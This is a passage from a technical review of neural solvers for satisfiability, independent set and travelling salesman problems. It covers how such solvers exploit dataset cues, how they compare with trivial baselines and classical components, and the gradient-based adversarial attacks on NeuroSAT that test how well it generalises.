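Selsam and colleagues also tried an LSTM on formulas with 40 variables, and it could not get more than 50% right even on its own training set. The LSTM in the query containment experiment reached 94.2%. The two experiments used different problems and input formats, so the gap cannot be attributed to cues in the query data alone. An LSTM is poorly suited to formulas because it has to learn that the order of the clauses does not matter, while NeuroSAT's graph has no order. The LSTM's failure on SR data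 shows that the labels are not easy to predict from the clause list, but it does not rule out every possible cue.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how much the training data determine what a network learns. Selsam and colleagues trained the NeuroSAT architecture on a different dataset, in which every unsatisfiable formula contained a small contradiction. The resulting network, NeuroUNSAT, learned to detect these contradictions instead of searching for satisfying assignments. They saw this as useful because knowing which variables are involved can help to construct a proof of unsatisfiability. But some unsatisfiable formulas have no small contradiction, and a network that detects only small contradictions has no good basis for classifying those formulas.

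The SR design also has a drawback. Every satisfiable formula it produces is one literal away from being unsatisfiable, and every unsatisfiable one would become satisfiable if its last clause were removed. An unsatisfiable formula therefore never contains two separate contradictions, and all the solutions of a satisfiable one agree on the variables in its last clause. Removing the crude cues this way restricts the data to a narrow range of formulas, and a good score on them is little evidence of how the network will do on others. A good score also doesn't guarantee that the network will respond correctly to other small changes, which attacks on NeuroSAT test.

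### Tour length as a possible cue

For DTSP, Prates and colleagues made two questions from each map. These are also a matched pair because they differ only in the target, so a rule that ignores the target gets exactly 50% accuracy.

A rule that uses the target can do better without searching for a tour. When cities are scattered at random in a square, the length of the shortest tour grows roughly with the square root of their number. A program could estimate the optimum from the number of cities alone and answer "yes" whenever the target is above the estimate. Suppose the errors of such estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $s$, as a fraction of the optimum. If the target is a fraction $d$ away from the optimum, the program is right with probability

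$$\Phi(d/s),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

With $s$ = 2.4%, this formula closely reproduces all four of DTSP's accuracies, from 66% for targets 1% away from the optimum to almost 100% for targets 10% away. DTSP performs like a program that estimates the optimal length with a typical error of 2.4% and compares the estimate with the target. This does not prove that the network works this way, but it shows that a program could reach these accuracies without finding a tour.

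The number of cities alone could explain the scores only if optimal lengths varied by no more than about 2.4% between maps of the same size. If they vary more, DTSP must be using information about the distances between cities, though this might be as simple as their average. The optimal lengths that Concorde computed for the test maps would be enough to check both possibilities.

### How to check for cues

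The easiest check is to run trivial classifiers on the same test set, such as one that always gives the most common answer and one that applies logistic regression to simple counts. Another is to hide a part of the input that is essential to the answer, for example by showing a network only one of the two queries in a query containment problem. If the network is still more accurate than always giving the most common answer, the data contain a cue. A network that scores well above all these baselines has learned something they don't capture, but it could still be relying on a more complicated cue. For example, logistic regression on counts might well miss the planted contradictions that NeuroUNSAT learned to find.

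Matched pairs rule out whole families of cues at once, if researchers keep the pairs together when they analyse the results. A learned solver with accuracy $a$ on complete pairs must give two different answers on at least a share $2a - 1$ of them. Reporting the actual share, and how often both answers were right, would show how far the solver responds to the detail that decides the label. Building matched pairs requires a small change that is certain to reverse the answer. SR finds one by calling a classical solver after adding each clause, which is practical only for formulas that the classical solver can handle quickly.

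Testing on data from a second generator can reveal cues nobody thought of. Besides SR, Mojžíšek and colleagues use random formulas with exactly three literals per clause and 4.26 clauses per variable, so the ratio is again useless as a cue. They also cite a 2023 review by Li and colleagues, which found that networks trained on SR data transferred best to formulas from other sources. This may be because SR contains fewer misleading cues than other generators, although its mixture of clause lengths could also help.

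A lower score on the second generator may only mean that its formulas are harder. Formula size has a large effect. Mojžíšek and colleagues test only on the largest formulas in each size range, and note that Li and colleagues got better results partly because their test sets included smaller formulas. The balance of labels can also differ. In one of the test sets with 4.26 clauses per variable, 55.5% of the formulas are satisfiable, so a program that always answers "satisfiable" scores 55.5% instead of the 50% it would get on SR. Training a new network on the second generator helps to separate these explanations. If the new network does well where the old one failed, the formulas were not too hard for that kind of network.

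For satisfiable formulas, researchers can avoid much of the problem by asking the network for a satisfying assignment, since a cue that reveals the label does not supply a correct value for every variable. Mojžíšek and colleagues trained networks to do this. In a comparison on 40-variable formulas, their best network found a satisfying assignment for 68.8% of the satisfiable ones. They also report a decision accuracy of 84.4% for this network, but they treat its answer as "unsatisfiable" whenever it fails to find an assignment. Every unsatisfiable formula therefore counts as correct, and a network that never found an assignment would still score 50%.

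## Good scores that a simple rule or a classical component would also earn

A learned solver's network may contribute little to its score, even when the solver has to output a tour or an independent set and so can't score well by guessing a label. Many learned solvers combine a network with classical algorithms that do well without it, and on easy instances a simple rule may match both. Researchers can check how much the network contributes by replacing it with something trivial and repeating the test.

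### Random numbers in place of the network

In 2018, Li, Chen and Koltun published an influential learned solver for the maximum independent set problem. Its GNN gives each node a probability of belonging to the largest set. The solver goes through the nodes from most to least probable, adding each one and ruling out its neighbours, until it reaches a node it has already ruled out. It stores this partial solution in a queue and later extends it by running the network on the undecided nodes. Each run outputs 32 alternative lists of probabilities, so the partial solutions form a tree.

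The solver also borrows two routines from KaMIS, a classical solver for the same problem. The first, graph reduction, shrinks the graph by making choices that are certain to be safe. For example, if a node has only one neighbour, some maximum independent set contains that node, because the node can replace its neighbour in any set that contains the neighbour. On the chain a–b–c–d–e, this rule takes a and deletes b, which leaves c with one neighbour. It then takes c, deletes d and takes e, which solves the problem without search.

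The second routine, local search, tries to enlarge a finished set through small changes, such as removing one node and adding two. From {a, d}, it can remove d and add c and e. No such swap is possible from {b, d}, so local search can get stuck on a set that is not the largest.

In *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this solver and tested it with different parts switched on. One test collection, SATLIB, has 500 graphs with 1,209 to 1,347 nodes that encode hard satisfiability formulas. Each clause becomes three connected nodes, one per literal, and edges also join literals that contradict each other. A satisfying assignment corresponds to an independent set with one node from every clause. The network had trained on SATLIB graphs, and the solver had 30 seconds for each graph.

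| Version of the tree search | Graphs with any solution | Average set size on those graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Network only | 2 | 340.50 |
| Network, improved queue | 211 | 356.93 |
| Network, reduction and local search | 500 | 426.25 |
| Random numbers, reduction, local search and improved queue | 500 | 426.48 |

With reduction and local search, random numbers did as well as the trained network. The last two rows also differ in how the solver manages its queue, which could hide a small benefit from the network. However, Li, Chen and Koltun's own code averaged 426.39 with reduction and local search but without the queue changes, and results on other collections were just as close. On a set of protein networks, for instance, the averages were 1,002.67 with the trained network and 1,002.79 with random numbers.

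Average set size is also a lenient measure here. If a formula has 426 clauses, a set of 425 nodes is 99.8% of the maximum, but the corresponding assignment leaves a clause unsatisfied. Neither average shows how many formulas the solver solved.

The network was somewhat informative on small random graphs. When Böther and colleagues switched off the classical routines, it gave slightly larger sets than random numbers did. But random numbers did better on graphs from the website Reddit.

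The result was different for Learning What to Defer (LwD), a solver that Ahn, Seo and Shin trained by reinforcement learning. In each round, its network decides on some nodes and leaves the rest for later. Replacing the network's output with random numbers made the solutions noticeably worse. LwD had trained only on SATLIB graphs, but it found nearly optimal sets in all but one of the collections, so its network had learned something that carries over to other graphs.

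LwD ran without reduction or local search, so its results depended more on its network. A random-output test measures what a network adds to the specific algorithms used with it, so a network that adds nothing to a strong search might still help a weak one.

### The smallest-degree rule

A second kind of test compares the whole solver with a simple rule. The smallest-degree rule adds the node with the fewest neighbours (the lowest degree) to the set, deletes that node and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats until no nodes are left. It is greedy, meaning it takes whatever looks best at the moment and never reverses a choice.

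The rule can fail on small graphs. Suppose a node $v$ has three neighbours with no edges between them, and each neighbour is also connected to all three corners of a triangle. Node $v$ has degree 3, its neighbours have degree 4 and the corners have degree 5. The rule therefore takes $v$, deletes its neighbours, and can then take only one corner. This gives a set of two nodes, while the neighbours of $v$ would have made a set of three.

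In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) compared this rule with recent learned solvers and noted that most papers on such solvers omit it. They trained each network on 4,000 graphs generated the same way as the test graphs, so the test conditions favoured learning. They kept the best of 20 attempts for each learned solver and for the rule, which breaks ties at random.

The table includes LwD and two other learned solvers, LTFT and DIFUSCO. LTFT uses a network to choose one node at a time. DIFUSCO is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into scores for all the nodes at once. ReduMIS is a version of KaMIS and ran on a single processor thread. The first two columns are for random graphs with 1,000 nodes. RB graphs are random graphs designed to be difficult, here with 800 to 1,200 nodes.

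| Average set size | Random, average degree 10 | Random, average degree 100 | RB | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest-degree rule | 303.25 | 60.63 | 39.16 | 350.73 |
| LTFT | 297.00 | 60.88 | 38.32 | 343.35 |
| DIFUSCO | 303.88 | 55.38 | 36.22 | 350.72 |
| LwD | 311.25 | 63.88 | 32.55 | 350.73 |
| ReduMIS | 316.13 | 66.63 | 42.95 | 350.66 |

At average degree 10, DIFUSCO and the smallest-degree rule both find sets 96% as large as those of ReduMIS. At average degree 100, DIFUSCO's sets are about 9% smaller than the rule's, while LwD closes just over half of the gap between the rule and ReduMIS. On the RB graphs, though, every learned solver does worse than the rule, and LwD does worst. Each random setting had only eight test graphs, so the quarter-node difference between LTFT and the rule at average degree 100 means little.

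Nearly all the methods tie on the Reddit graphs. These have 509 nodes and 595 edges on average, so many are probably close to trees, which are connected graphs without cycles. Every tree has a node with at most one neighbour, and taking it is always safe, so the smallest-degree rule always finds a maximum independent set. A few cycles make little difference. Wu and colleagues found a similar near-tie on small, dense graphs of scientific collaborations, and describe both datasets as algorithmically "easy". Success on graphs like these can't distinguish a sophisticated solver from a trivial one, so some researchers build benchmarks from hard instances, as Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) do in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*.

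### Comparing a solver's choices with the rule's

Two methods can earn similar scores without working alike. LTFT picks one node at a time, so Wu and colleagues could check how often it followed the simple rule of picking a node of the smallest available degree. On most random graphs with an average degree of at least 30, it did so in over 85% of rounds, so the network had learned something close to a rule that needs no training. Where it followed the rule less often, it did worse than the rule.

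Most of the other solvers do not pick nodes one by one, so Wu and colleagues devised a method called serialization, which turns a finished set into a sequence of choices. At each step, it finds the node in the set with the smallest degree. The choice agrees with the greedy rule if no node in the remaining graph has a smaller degree. The method then records the node, deletes it and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats. Ties can affect the result, so they serialized each set 100 times and kept the sequence that agreed with the greedy rule most often.

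In the seven-node example, the best set consists of the three neighbours of $v$. The first neighbour has degree 4 while $v$ has degree 3, so choosing that neighbour disagrees with the rule. Deleting it and its neighbours removes $v$ and the whole triangle. The other two neighbours of $v$ are then isolated, and choosing them agrees with the rule.

On large graphs, ReduMIS, LwD and the other strong solvers often departed from the greedy rule in the first third of the sequence and mostly agreed with it afterwards. DIFUSCO's agreement with the rule was low throughout. Wu and colleagues suggest that the rule makes short-sighted choices early on but is very effective later, and that a network could choose the first few nodes and the rule could choose the rest.

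Some of the late agreement is unavoidable, because the remaining graph becomes sparse and any good set has to include its isolated nodes. Low agreement late in the sequence therefore suggests that a set has missed easy improvements. Local search confirmed this for DIFUSCO. On random graphs with 3,000 nodes and an average degree of 30, local search enlarged DIFUSCO's sets by 29 nodes on average, to 442.75, but LwD's by less than one. The smallest-degree rule reached 451.88 without local search.

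### Heat maps for the travelling salesman problem

Several learned solvers for large TSP instances have a network produce a heat map, a table that scores each connection between two cities by how likely it is to be in the shortest tour. ConvTSP outputs such a table. In these solvers, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) then builds a tour and repeatedly replaces some of its connections, favouring replacements with high scores.

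Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Rethinking Post-Hoc Search-Based Neural Approaches*, replaced the network with a formula that they call SoftDist. It scores the connection from city $i$ to city $j$ by

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the cities. The only adjustable number is $\tau$, which controls how strongly the formula favours short connections. Xia and colleagues set it by trying different values on training maps, and chose 0.0066 for maps with 500 cities. With this value, a city whose only neighbours are at distances 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 gives them scores of about 81%, 18% and 1%.

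The table shows optimality gaps for SoftDist, four learned heat maps, and a blank heat map that gives every connection the same score. One of the learned heat maps comes from ATT-GCN, a solver that uses the same type of network as ConvTSP. The table covers both the default search settings and alternative settings from an earlier paper.

| Heat map | 500 cities, default | 1,000 cities, default | 500 cities, alternative | 1,000 cities, alternative |
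|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | not reported | not reported | 1.06% | 1.85% |
| SoftDist | 1.44% | 2.20% | 1.03% | 1.73% |
| ATT-GCN | 1.64% | 2.37% | 1.02% | 1.58% |
| DIMES | 1.77% | 2.44% | 1.26% | 2.11% |
| UTSP | 3.41% | 4.40% | 1.09% | 1.65% |
| DIFUSCO | 0.51% | 1.18% | 0.90% | 1.56% |

Under the default settings, the formula beat every learned heat map except DIFUSCO's. Under the alternative settings, even the blank heat map came within 0.2 percentage points of the best result for 500 cities and beat two of the learned ones. The search also took less than half as long as under the default settings. At 1,000 cities, three of the learned heat maps were 0.2 to 0.3 points better than the blank one, so their networks contributed something.

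DIFUSCO's default results are the strongest evidence for a learned heat map. But DIFUSCO was trained on solved problems of each size, and for 500 cities, producing the heat maps took about twice as long as searching with them. SoftDist produced its heat maps in almost no time, and a fairer comparison would have given its search the time saved.

Neither DIFUSCO's search nor SoftDist was competitive with LKH-3, a classical heuristic solver. With the same hardware and search time, LKH-3's optimality gap at 500 cities was about 2% as large as DIFUSCO's and less than 1% as large as SoftDist's.

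Search settings can easily distort such comparisons, so in *Beyond the Heatmap*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned the search separately for each heat map. With DIMES heat maps for 10,000 cities, changing only the search settings moved the gap between 4.86% and 91.31%. They also found that a simple heat map based on each city's nearest neighbours could match or beat the learned ones when the search was well tuned.

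### Solvers that favour the nearest city

Simple heat maps work well because shortest tours mostly use short connections. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Learning-Based TSP-Solvers Tend to Be Overly Greedy*, measure this with the nearest-neighbour density, the share of cities that are next to their nearest neighbour on the shortest tour. The density is about 0.87 for 20 to 50 cities placed uniformly at random, but only about 0.75 for clustered layouts they devised, where cities are dense near the centre and sparse towards the edges.

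One argument is that networks trained on uniform maps may overgeneralize from a regularity in those maps and choose the nearest city too often. In one test, a transformer-based solver more often missed the optimum by over 0.1% on low-density maps. This fits the argument, but such maps may be harder for any solver.

The preference for near neighbours can mislead a solver when cities are laid out regularly. Suppose there are two parallel rows of ten cities, with the cities in each row 0.1 apart and the rows 0.05 apart. Every city's nearest neighbour is the one directly opposite. The shortest tour runs along one row and back along the other, with a length of 1.9, so only the four cities at the ends come directly before or after their nearest neighbours in the tour. A solver that starts at one end and always goes to the nearest unvisited city zigzags between the rows and produces a tour of length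 2.3, which is 21% longer than the shortest.

Li and Zhang report that several learned solvers did badly on a similar layout. (They write that its density is close to zero when there are many cities. With the distance between the lines fixed, the opposite is true, because the cities along each line eventually become closer together than the lines.)

Learned solvers don't always choose the nearest city. On random maps with 100 cities, that rule gives tours about 25% longer than the optimum, whereas ConvTSP's tours were 8.38% longer even with greedy search. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reports gaps from the optimum of 1.06% and 1.49% for two newer solvers, L2C-Insert and LEHD, on clustered maps, using greedy choices without further search. An older solver, AM, had a gap of 41.4% on the same maps. A strong bias towards near cities therefore seems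 to be a weakness of particular networks, not of learned solvers in general.

The preference also appears in real-world data. Li and Zhang calculated the density for 38 maps in TSPLIB, a standard collection that includes real cities and drilling plans for circuit boards. The density was above 0.75 on all of them and above 0.9 on many.

### Easy rules and spurious features

An easy rule works because of the problem's structure. Short connections help make short tours on any map, and choosing a low-degree node rules out few others in any graph. A spurious feature works only because of how someone made the dataset, as when formula length predicts satisfiability.

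A solver that achieves a small optimality gap with an easy rule is still useful on instances where the rule works, although the network may be unnecessary. An independent set of 60 nodes is a real solution of that size, whatever rule produced it. In contrast, a classifier that relies on a spurious feature such as formula length has not solved anything. Researchers can remove a spurious feature by changing the data generator. To find out whether a network has learned more than an easy rule, they need to run the rule as a baseline and include instances on which it fails.

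Shoham, Haber and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank*, studied GNNs that look for the largest clique in a graph. On random graphs with a planted clique, the networks' embeddings ranked the nodes in exactly the order of their degrees. Ranking by degree is sound in principle, because every node in a clique of $k$ nodes has at least $k-1$ neighbours, but it can still be unreliable on some instances.

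Degree is better at identifying the members of a planted clique when the clique is large. In a random graph of 1,000 nodes where each pair is connected with probability 1/2, planting a clique of $k$ nodes gives each member about $(k-1)/2$ extra neighbours. Degrees in such a graph already vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 16. A clique of 100 nodes adds about 50 neighbours to each member, or roughly three standard deviations, which makes the members easy to spot. A clique of 30 adds about 15, which is less than one standard deviation and hard to distinguish from chance variation.

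In the intermediate range, a hand-designed step made up for the rule's weakness. When Shoham and colleagues took the highest-scoring nodes, they found cliques that averaged 55% of the maximum size. With the same trained network, they raised the average to 99% by repeatedly removing the lowest-scoring node and recomputing the scores until a clique remained.

The preference for near cities can become less like an easy rule and more like a spurious feature. Favouring short connections is reasonable on any map, but the 0.87 figure applies to uniform maps. A network that relies as heavily on nearness on every other kind of map has learned a property of its training data, as the two rows of cities show.

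### The case against replacing classical solvers

*Position: Neural Approximation Is Rarely Justified for Hard Combinatorial Problems*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that speed and solution quality should not be the main reasons for replacing a classical solver with a network, because current neural methods seldom offer a compelling advantage in either.

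The paper allows for exceptions when the wider system needs something that a solver can't provide. One exception is retrieval, where a classical solver might have to compare a query with every graph in a large database to find the best matches. A network can convert each graph into a list of numbers in advance, and a standard index can then quickly find the lists closest to the query's. Another exception is differentiability. Networks learn through small adjustments whose effects can be traced through every step of a calculation, but a solver's answer usually stays the same under small changes to its input and then jumps. Replacing the solver with a network allows the whole system to be trained together.

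The best reply is that a network can be useful without replacing a solver, and sometimes it clearly contributes, with LwD as the best example. Böther and colleagues found that on the DIMACS graphs, a standard set of difficult benchmarks, LwD reached nearly optimal solutions in 4 seconds on average, compared with 121 seconds for KaMIS. LwD used a graphics processor and KaMIS did not, but someone who needs a good answer quickly might still prefer LwD. Replacing the network's outputs with random ones made LwD worse, so the classical parts of the program can't account for all of its success.

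Results on one collection of independent set problems from Amazon weaken the argument that networks are more flexible because nobody has to design rules for each new problem. Only Gurobi, a general-purpose classical solver, solved these problems. The learned tree search ran out of memory, and KaMIS could not handle the large node weights, which shows that specialised solvers can also be inflexible.

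Another ICML 2026 paper, *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Must Explain When Neuralization Adds Value*, makes a more optimistic case for building algorithms into trainable networks, but also argues that researchers need to explain when doing so is justified. Hybrid solvers are promising candidates. *DualCert* (2026) describes a learning-based TSP solver whose tours for 500 to 2,000 cities are on average less than 0.09% longer than reference tours from LKH-3. On clustered maps with 1,000 cities, its tours are about 0.1% shorter. These results are much closer to LKH-3 than those of the heat-map solvers, but the gaps alone do not show how much of the quality comes from learning.

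## Attacks on satisfiability solvers

An adversarial attack tests a particular solver on formulas outside the fixed test set, whereas trivial baselines and matched pairs help researchers judge the test set itself. The attack takes a formula from the set, changes it slightly, and searches for a version that the solver gets wrong. Geisler and colleagues designed such attacks for satisfiability and used them to test NeuroSAT.

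### What the attack maximises

An attack starts with a trained solver $f$ and a test instance $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. It uses the solver's loss $\ell$, a number that is close to zero when the solver gives the correct answer with high confidence and large when it confidently gives the wrong one. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the instance:

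$$\max_{\tilde{x} \in G(x, y)} \ell(f(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y})$$

Here $G(x, y)$ is the set of altered instances the attack may use, and $\tilde{y}$ is the correct answer to the altered instance $\tilde{x}$. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test instances on which the solver is still right after the attack.

The attacker has to know $\tilde{y}$ to use this formula. Geisler and colleagues therefore allow only changes that are sound, meaning that the correct answer after the change is provably known, and efficient, meaning that this answer can be found without running a classical solver.

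Without soundness, the attack could count a solver's correct answers as errors. Suppose it could edit satisfiable formulas freely but still counted "satisfiable" as the correct answer. If an edit made a formula unsatisfiable, a perfect solver would change its answer, and the attack would record a success. The attack would find such an edit quickly on SR formulas, the matched pairs from NeuroSAT's generator, because negating one particular literal in each satisfiable formula makes it unsatisfiable.

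An attack may try many versions of each formula, so efficiency matters. Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026), in *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, timed how long it takes to make labelled formulas with a classical solver. Near the satisfiability threshold, one labelled pair took about 2 milliseconds with 50 variables, half a second with 200 and four seconds with 250. Solver calls are therefore fast enough for formulas of the sizes NeuroSAT trained on, which had at most 40 variables, but too slow for much larger ones. A gradient attack also passes through half-edited formulas, which no solver can label because they are not proper formulas.

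### Why a small change is not enough

Attacks on image classifiers usually limit the change to each pixel, on the assumption that a person would not notice a small change and that the correct label therefore stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this assumption can fail. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5.

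They also examined a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label on 87% of the test images when each pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then altered images by hand within that limit to try to make people see a different digit. The classifier's labels matched people's on only 12% of the altered images. The guarantee covered changes that should have changed the label.

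For satisfiability, no simple measure of size can solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a suitable distance measure is as hard as the classification task itself. A suitable measure would place every formula closer to all formulas with the same answer than to any formula with the opposite answer. Anyone who had one could decide whether a new formula is satisfiable by checking whether it is closer to a known satisfiable formula or a known unsatisfiable one.

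The number of edited literals doesn't show whether an edit preserves satisfiability, since the two formulas in an SR pair differ by one literal and have opposite labels. *Augment with Care* (2022) raises the same problem for training data. Standard ways of making extra training graphs, such as dropping nodes or changing links, don't take satisfiability into account, so in SR data they would produce many formulas with the wrong label.

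Geisler and colleagues therefore restrict both the kind and the number of changes the attack can make. The limit on number, called the budget, keeps the altered formula close to the original. With unlimited changes, an attack could turn a satisfiable formula into any other formula that has the same number of clauses and shares a solution with it, so the choice of test formula would hardly matter. The budget is not needed to protect the answer, which remains known after any number of sound changes.

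Sound changes to a formula also avoid a conflict that Tramèr and colleagues found with images, where making a classifier resist small changes could make it ignore important ones. Geisler and colleagues argue that a sufficiently expressive SAT solver does not have to trade accuracy for robustness, because a perfect solver would be right about every formula, including altered ones.

A solver can resist sound attacks without being good at solving. For example, a program that always answers "unsatisfiable" would give the same answer after any attack. Adversarial accuracy is therefore informative only alongside a measure on which such a program cannot score well, such as clean accuracy on matched pairs.

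### Three changes with a known answer

One of the permitted changes applies to satisfiable formulas and two apply to unsatisfiable ones.

**Editing literals in a satisfiable formula.** The attacker needs one satisfying assignment, which a classical solver can find once, before the attack begins. The attack may then add, remove or negate literals, as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that is true under that assignment. A clause is true when at least one of its literals is true, so the same assignment satisfies the altered formula.

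An attack on an unsatisfiable formula may delete any literals as long as no clause becomes empty. The altered formula is still unsatisfiable. Any assignment that satisfied it would make at least one literal true in each clause. That literal was also in the original clause, so the assignment would satisfy the original formula too, which is impossible.

The condition about empty clauses is needed because Geisler and colleagues count an empty clause as true. For example, deleting $\neg x$ from the unsatisfiable formula $(x) \land (\neg x)$ would leave the second clause empty, and setting $x$ to true would then satisfy the formula. Logicians usually count an empty clause as false, which would make the condition unnecessary.

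Adding clauses to an unsatisfiable formula leaves it unsatisfiable, because any assignment that satisfied the longer formula would also satisfy all the original clauses.

The rule for satisfiable formulas can be tried out on

$$(p \lor q \lor \neg r) \land (p \lor r).$$

Suppose the attacker's assignment makes $p$ false and $q$ and $r$ true. Then $q$ is the only true literal in the first clause, and $r$ is the only one in the second. The attack may remove any of the other literals. It may remove or negate $q$ only if it also adds another true literal to the first clause, and the same applies to $r$ in the second.

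| Formula | Edits | Permitted? | Satisfying assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p \lor q \lor \neg r) \land (p \lor r)$ | none | – | 5 |
| $(p \lor q \lor \neg r) \land (r)$ | 1 | yes | 3 |
| $(q) \land (r)$ | 3 | yes | 2 |
| $(\neg r) \land (r)$ | 3 | no | 0 |
| $(p \lor \neg q \lor \neg r) \land (p \lor r)$ | 1 | no | 5 |

The third and fourth rows both remove three literals, but only the fourth makes the formula unsatisfiable. The last row shows that the rule is stricter than necessary. It forbids negating $q$ because the attacker's assignment would then fail, even though five other assignments satisfy the resulting formula. An attacker who started from an assignment with $p$ true could have made this change.

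Researchers also use this reasoning to make training data. Gal and colleagues plant an assignment in each satisfiable formula and a small contradiction in each unsatisfiable one, much like the example generator that illustrated Yehuda and colleagues' theorem. This guarantees correct labels, but a program could again recognise the unsatisfiable formulas by searching for the planted contradiction.

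Many other changes are sound. *Augment with Care* suggests borrowing the routines that classical solvers use to simplify a formula, such as variable elimination. If $x$ appears only in $(x \lor y)$ and $(\neg x \lor z)$, a program can replace those two clauses with $(y \lor z)$. Any solution to the original clauses must make $y$ or $z$ true, because $x$ can satisfy only one of the two. Conversely, if $y$ or $z$ is true, some value of $x$ satisfies both original clauses.

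Reordering the clauses or renaming the variables is also sound, but it would be useless against NeuroSAT because Selsam and colleagues designed the network so that neither change can affect its answer.

### How the attack finds its edits

An SR formula with 40 variables has 80 possible literals and almost 200 clauses, so there are about 16,000 places where an attack could insert or remove a literal. There are roughly $3 \times 10^{35}$ ways to choose ten of these places, too many for an attack to try them all, even after excluding the choices that break the rules.

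Geisler and colleagues adapted a method that *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Editing a formula means adding or removing edges between literals and clauses in its graph. The method temporarily allows fractions of an edge, which makes it possible to use calculus.

1. **Relax the edges.** The attack gives each possible edit a value between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the edge as it was and 1 makes the edit completely. NeuroSAT multiplies the messages along each edge by a number, normally 0 or 1, so it can also run on fractional edges. An edge with a value of 0.3 carries 30% of the usual message.
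2. **Take a gradient step.** The attack runs the solver and computes the gradient of the loss, which indicates how much a slight increase in each value would raise or lower it. It then adjusts all the values at once in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. **Project onto the budget.** The values may now add up to more than the permitted number of edits. The attack replaces them with the closest set of values that fits the budget, by subtracting the same amount from each and setting any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. For example, suppose the budget is one edit and the values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 1.7. Subtracting 0.25 gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to 1.
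4. **Sample a formula.** After repeating the gradient and projection steps, the attack treats each value as the probability of making that edit. It draws several sets of edits, discards those that exceed the budget, and keeps the one that gives the highest loss.

An attack on formulas must also obey the soundness rules. One way is to pick a true literal in each clause of a satisfiable formula and never let the attack change it.

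The attack may miss the worst permitted change, because fractional edges only approximate the effect of whole edits and gradient steps can get stuck. The measured adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the solver's accuracy against the best possible attack with the same budget.

The attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient, so someone who could only submit formulas and read the answers could not run this attack. The results are therefore weak evidence about security, since few real attackers would have such access. This limitation matters much less for measuring how well a solver generalises, which is the purpose Geisler and colleagues give for their work. The researchers have the weights, and the correct answer to the altered formula does not depend on how they found it.

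### Results on NeuroSAT

Geisler and colleagues found that the learned solvers they attacked, including a retrained NeuroSAT, did not generalise well to small changes in an instance. Because the changes are sound, these failures are errors by the solvers rather than the result of wrong labels.

Random changes of the kinds the attack is allowed to make are a useful control. If they lower the solver's accuracy as much as the attack does, almost any departure from the training data makes the solver fail. If they lower it only a little, the solver can handle most altered versions of a formula, and the attack has found rare exceptions.

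A single literal sometimes decides whether a formula is satisfiable, so a good solver has to respond to it, whereas it would be suspicious if two pixels could change an image classifier's answer. NeuroSAT's high clean accuracy on SR pairs shows that it often responds to such literals. The attack shows that NeuroSAT also changes its prediction after edits that don't affect satisfiability.

This result applies to a retrained network, not the original NeuroSAT, which trained on millions of formulas. The amount of training may affect how reliable the learned procedure is, so an attack on the original could have been more or less successful.

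Critics can also object that the altered formulas may be unlike any that people need to solve. They come from a search for formulas on which NeuroSAT fails, not from scheduling or circuit-design problems. Someone who wants to solve scheduling problems needs to know how often a solver fails on scheduling formulas, and adversarial accuracy does not measure that.

Geisler and colleagues reply that every altered formula is a valid instance with a definite answer, and that a network that had learned to decide satisfiability would give that answer. This is a good reply to the claim that a network has learned to solve SAT in general, but it is much less relevant to the narrower claim that a network is useful for formulas from a particular source. Accuracy on unaltered SR formulas does not establish the narrower claim either, because these formulas do not come from applications.

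A more restricted attack could make the results more relevant to users. Gal and colleagues' generator imitates a chosen collection of formulas in the lengths of the clauses, how unevenly the variables appear, and how many literals in each clause are true under the planted assignment. If an attack that had to preserve these statistics still succeeded, unusual values of them could not explain the failures.

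### Why satisfiable formulas should be easier to attack

Even without an attack, NeuroSAT makes most of its errors on satisfiable formulas, because it answers "unsatisfiable" by default until it finds a solution. Selsam and colleagues found that it never predicts "unsatisfiable" with high confidence. To cause an error on a satisfiable formula, an attack only has to keep NeuroSAT from finding a solution in the available rounds, but on an unsatisfiable formula it has to make NeuroSAT behave as if it had found a solution when none exists.

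Later work supports this account. Mojžíšek and colleagues analysed similar networks and concluded that they perform something close to a continuous search for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. The number of unsatisfied clauses drops quickly in the first rounds and then more slowly. The search can get stuck at an assignment that no small adjustment improves, and different random starting embeddings can lead to different results.

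Their networks often failed on satisfiable formulas because they stopped too early or started from a bad initial state. On 40-variable formulas, decision accuracy rose from 84% with a single run of 25 rounds to 93% with five random starts and 125 rounds. Since this measure counts every unsatisfiable formula as correct, the share of satisfiable formulas solved must have risen from about 68% to about 86%. Running NeuroSAT for more rounds on the attacked formulas would show how many of its errors come from stopping too early.

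This also suggests that NeuroSAT has learned a real but unreliable search procedure rather than a spurious feature such as formula length. An attack on a satisfiable formula can succeed by disrupting that search.

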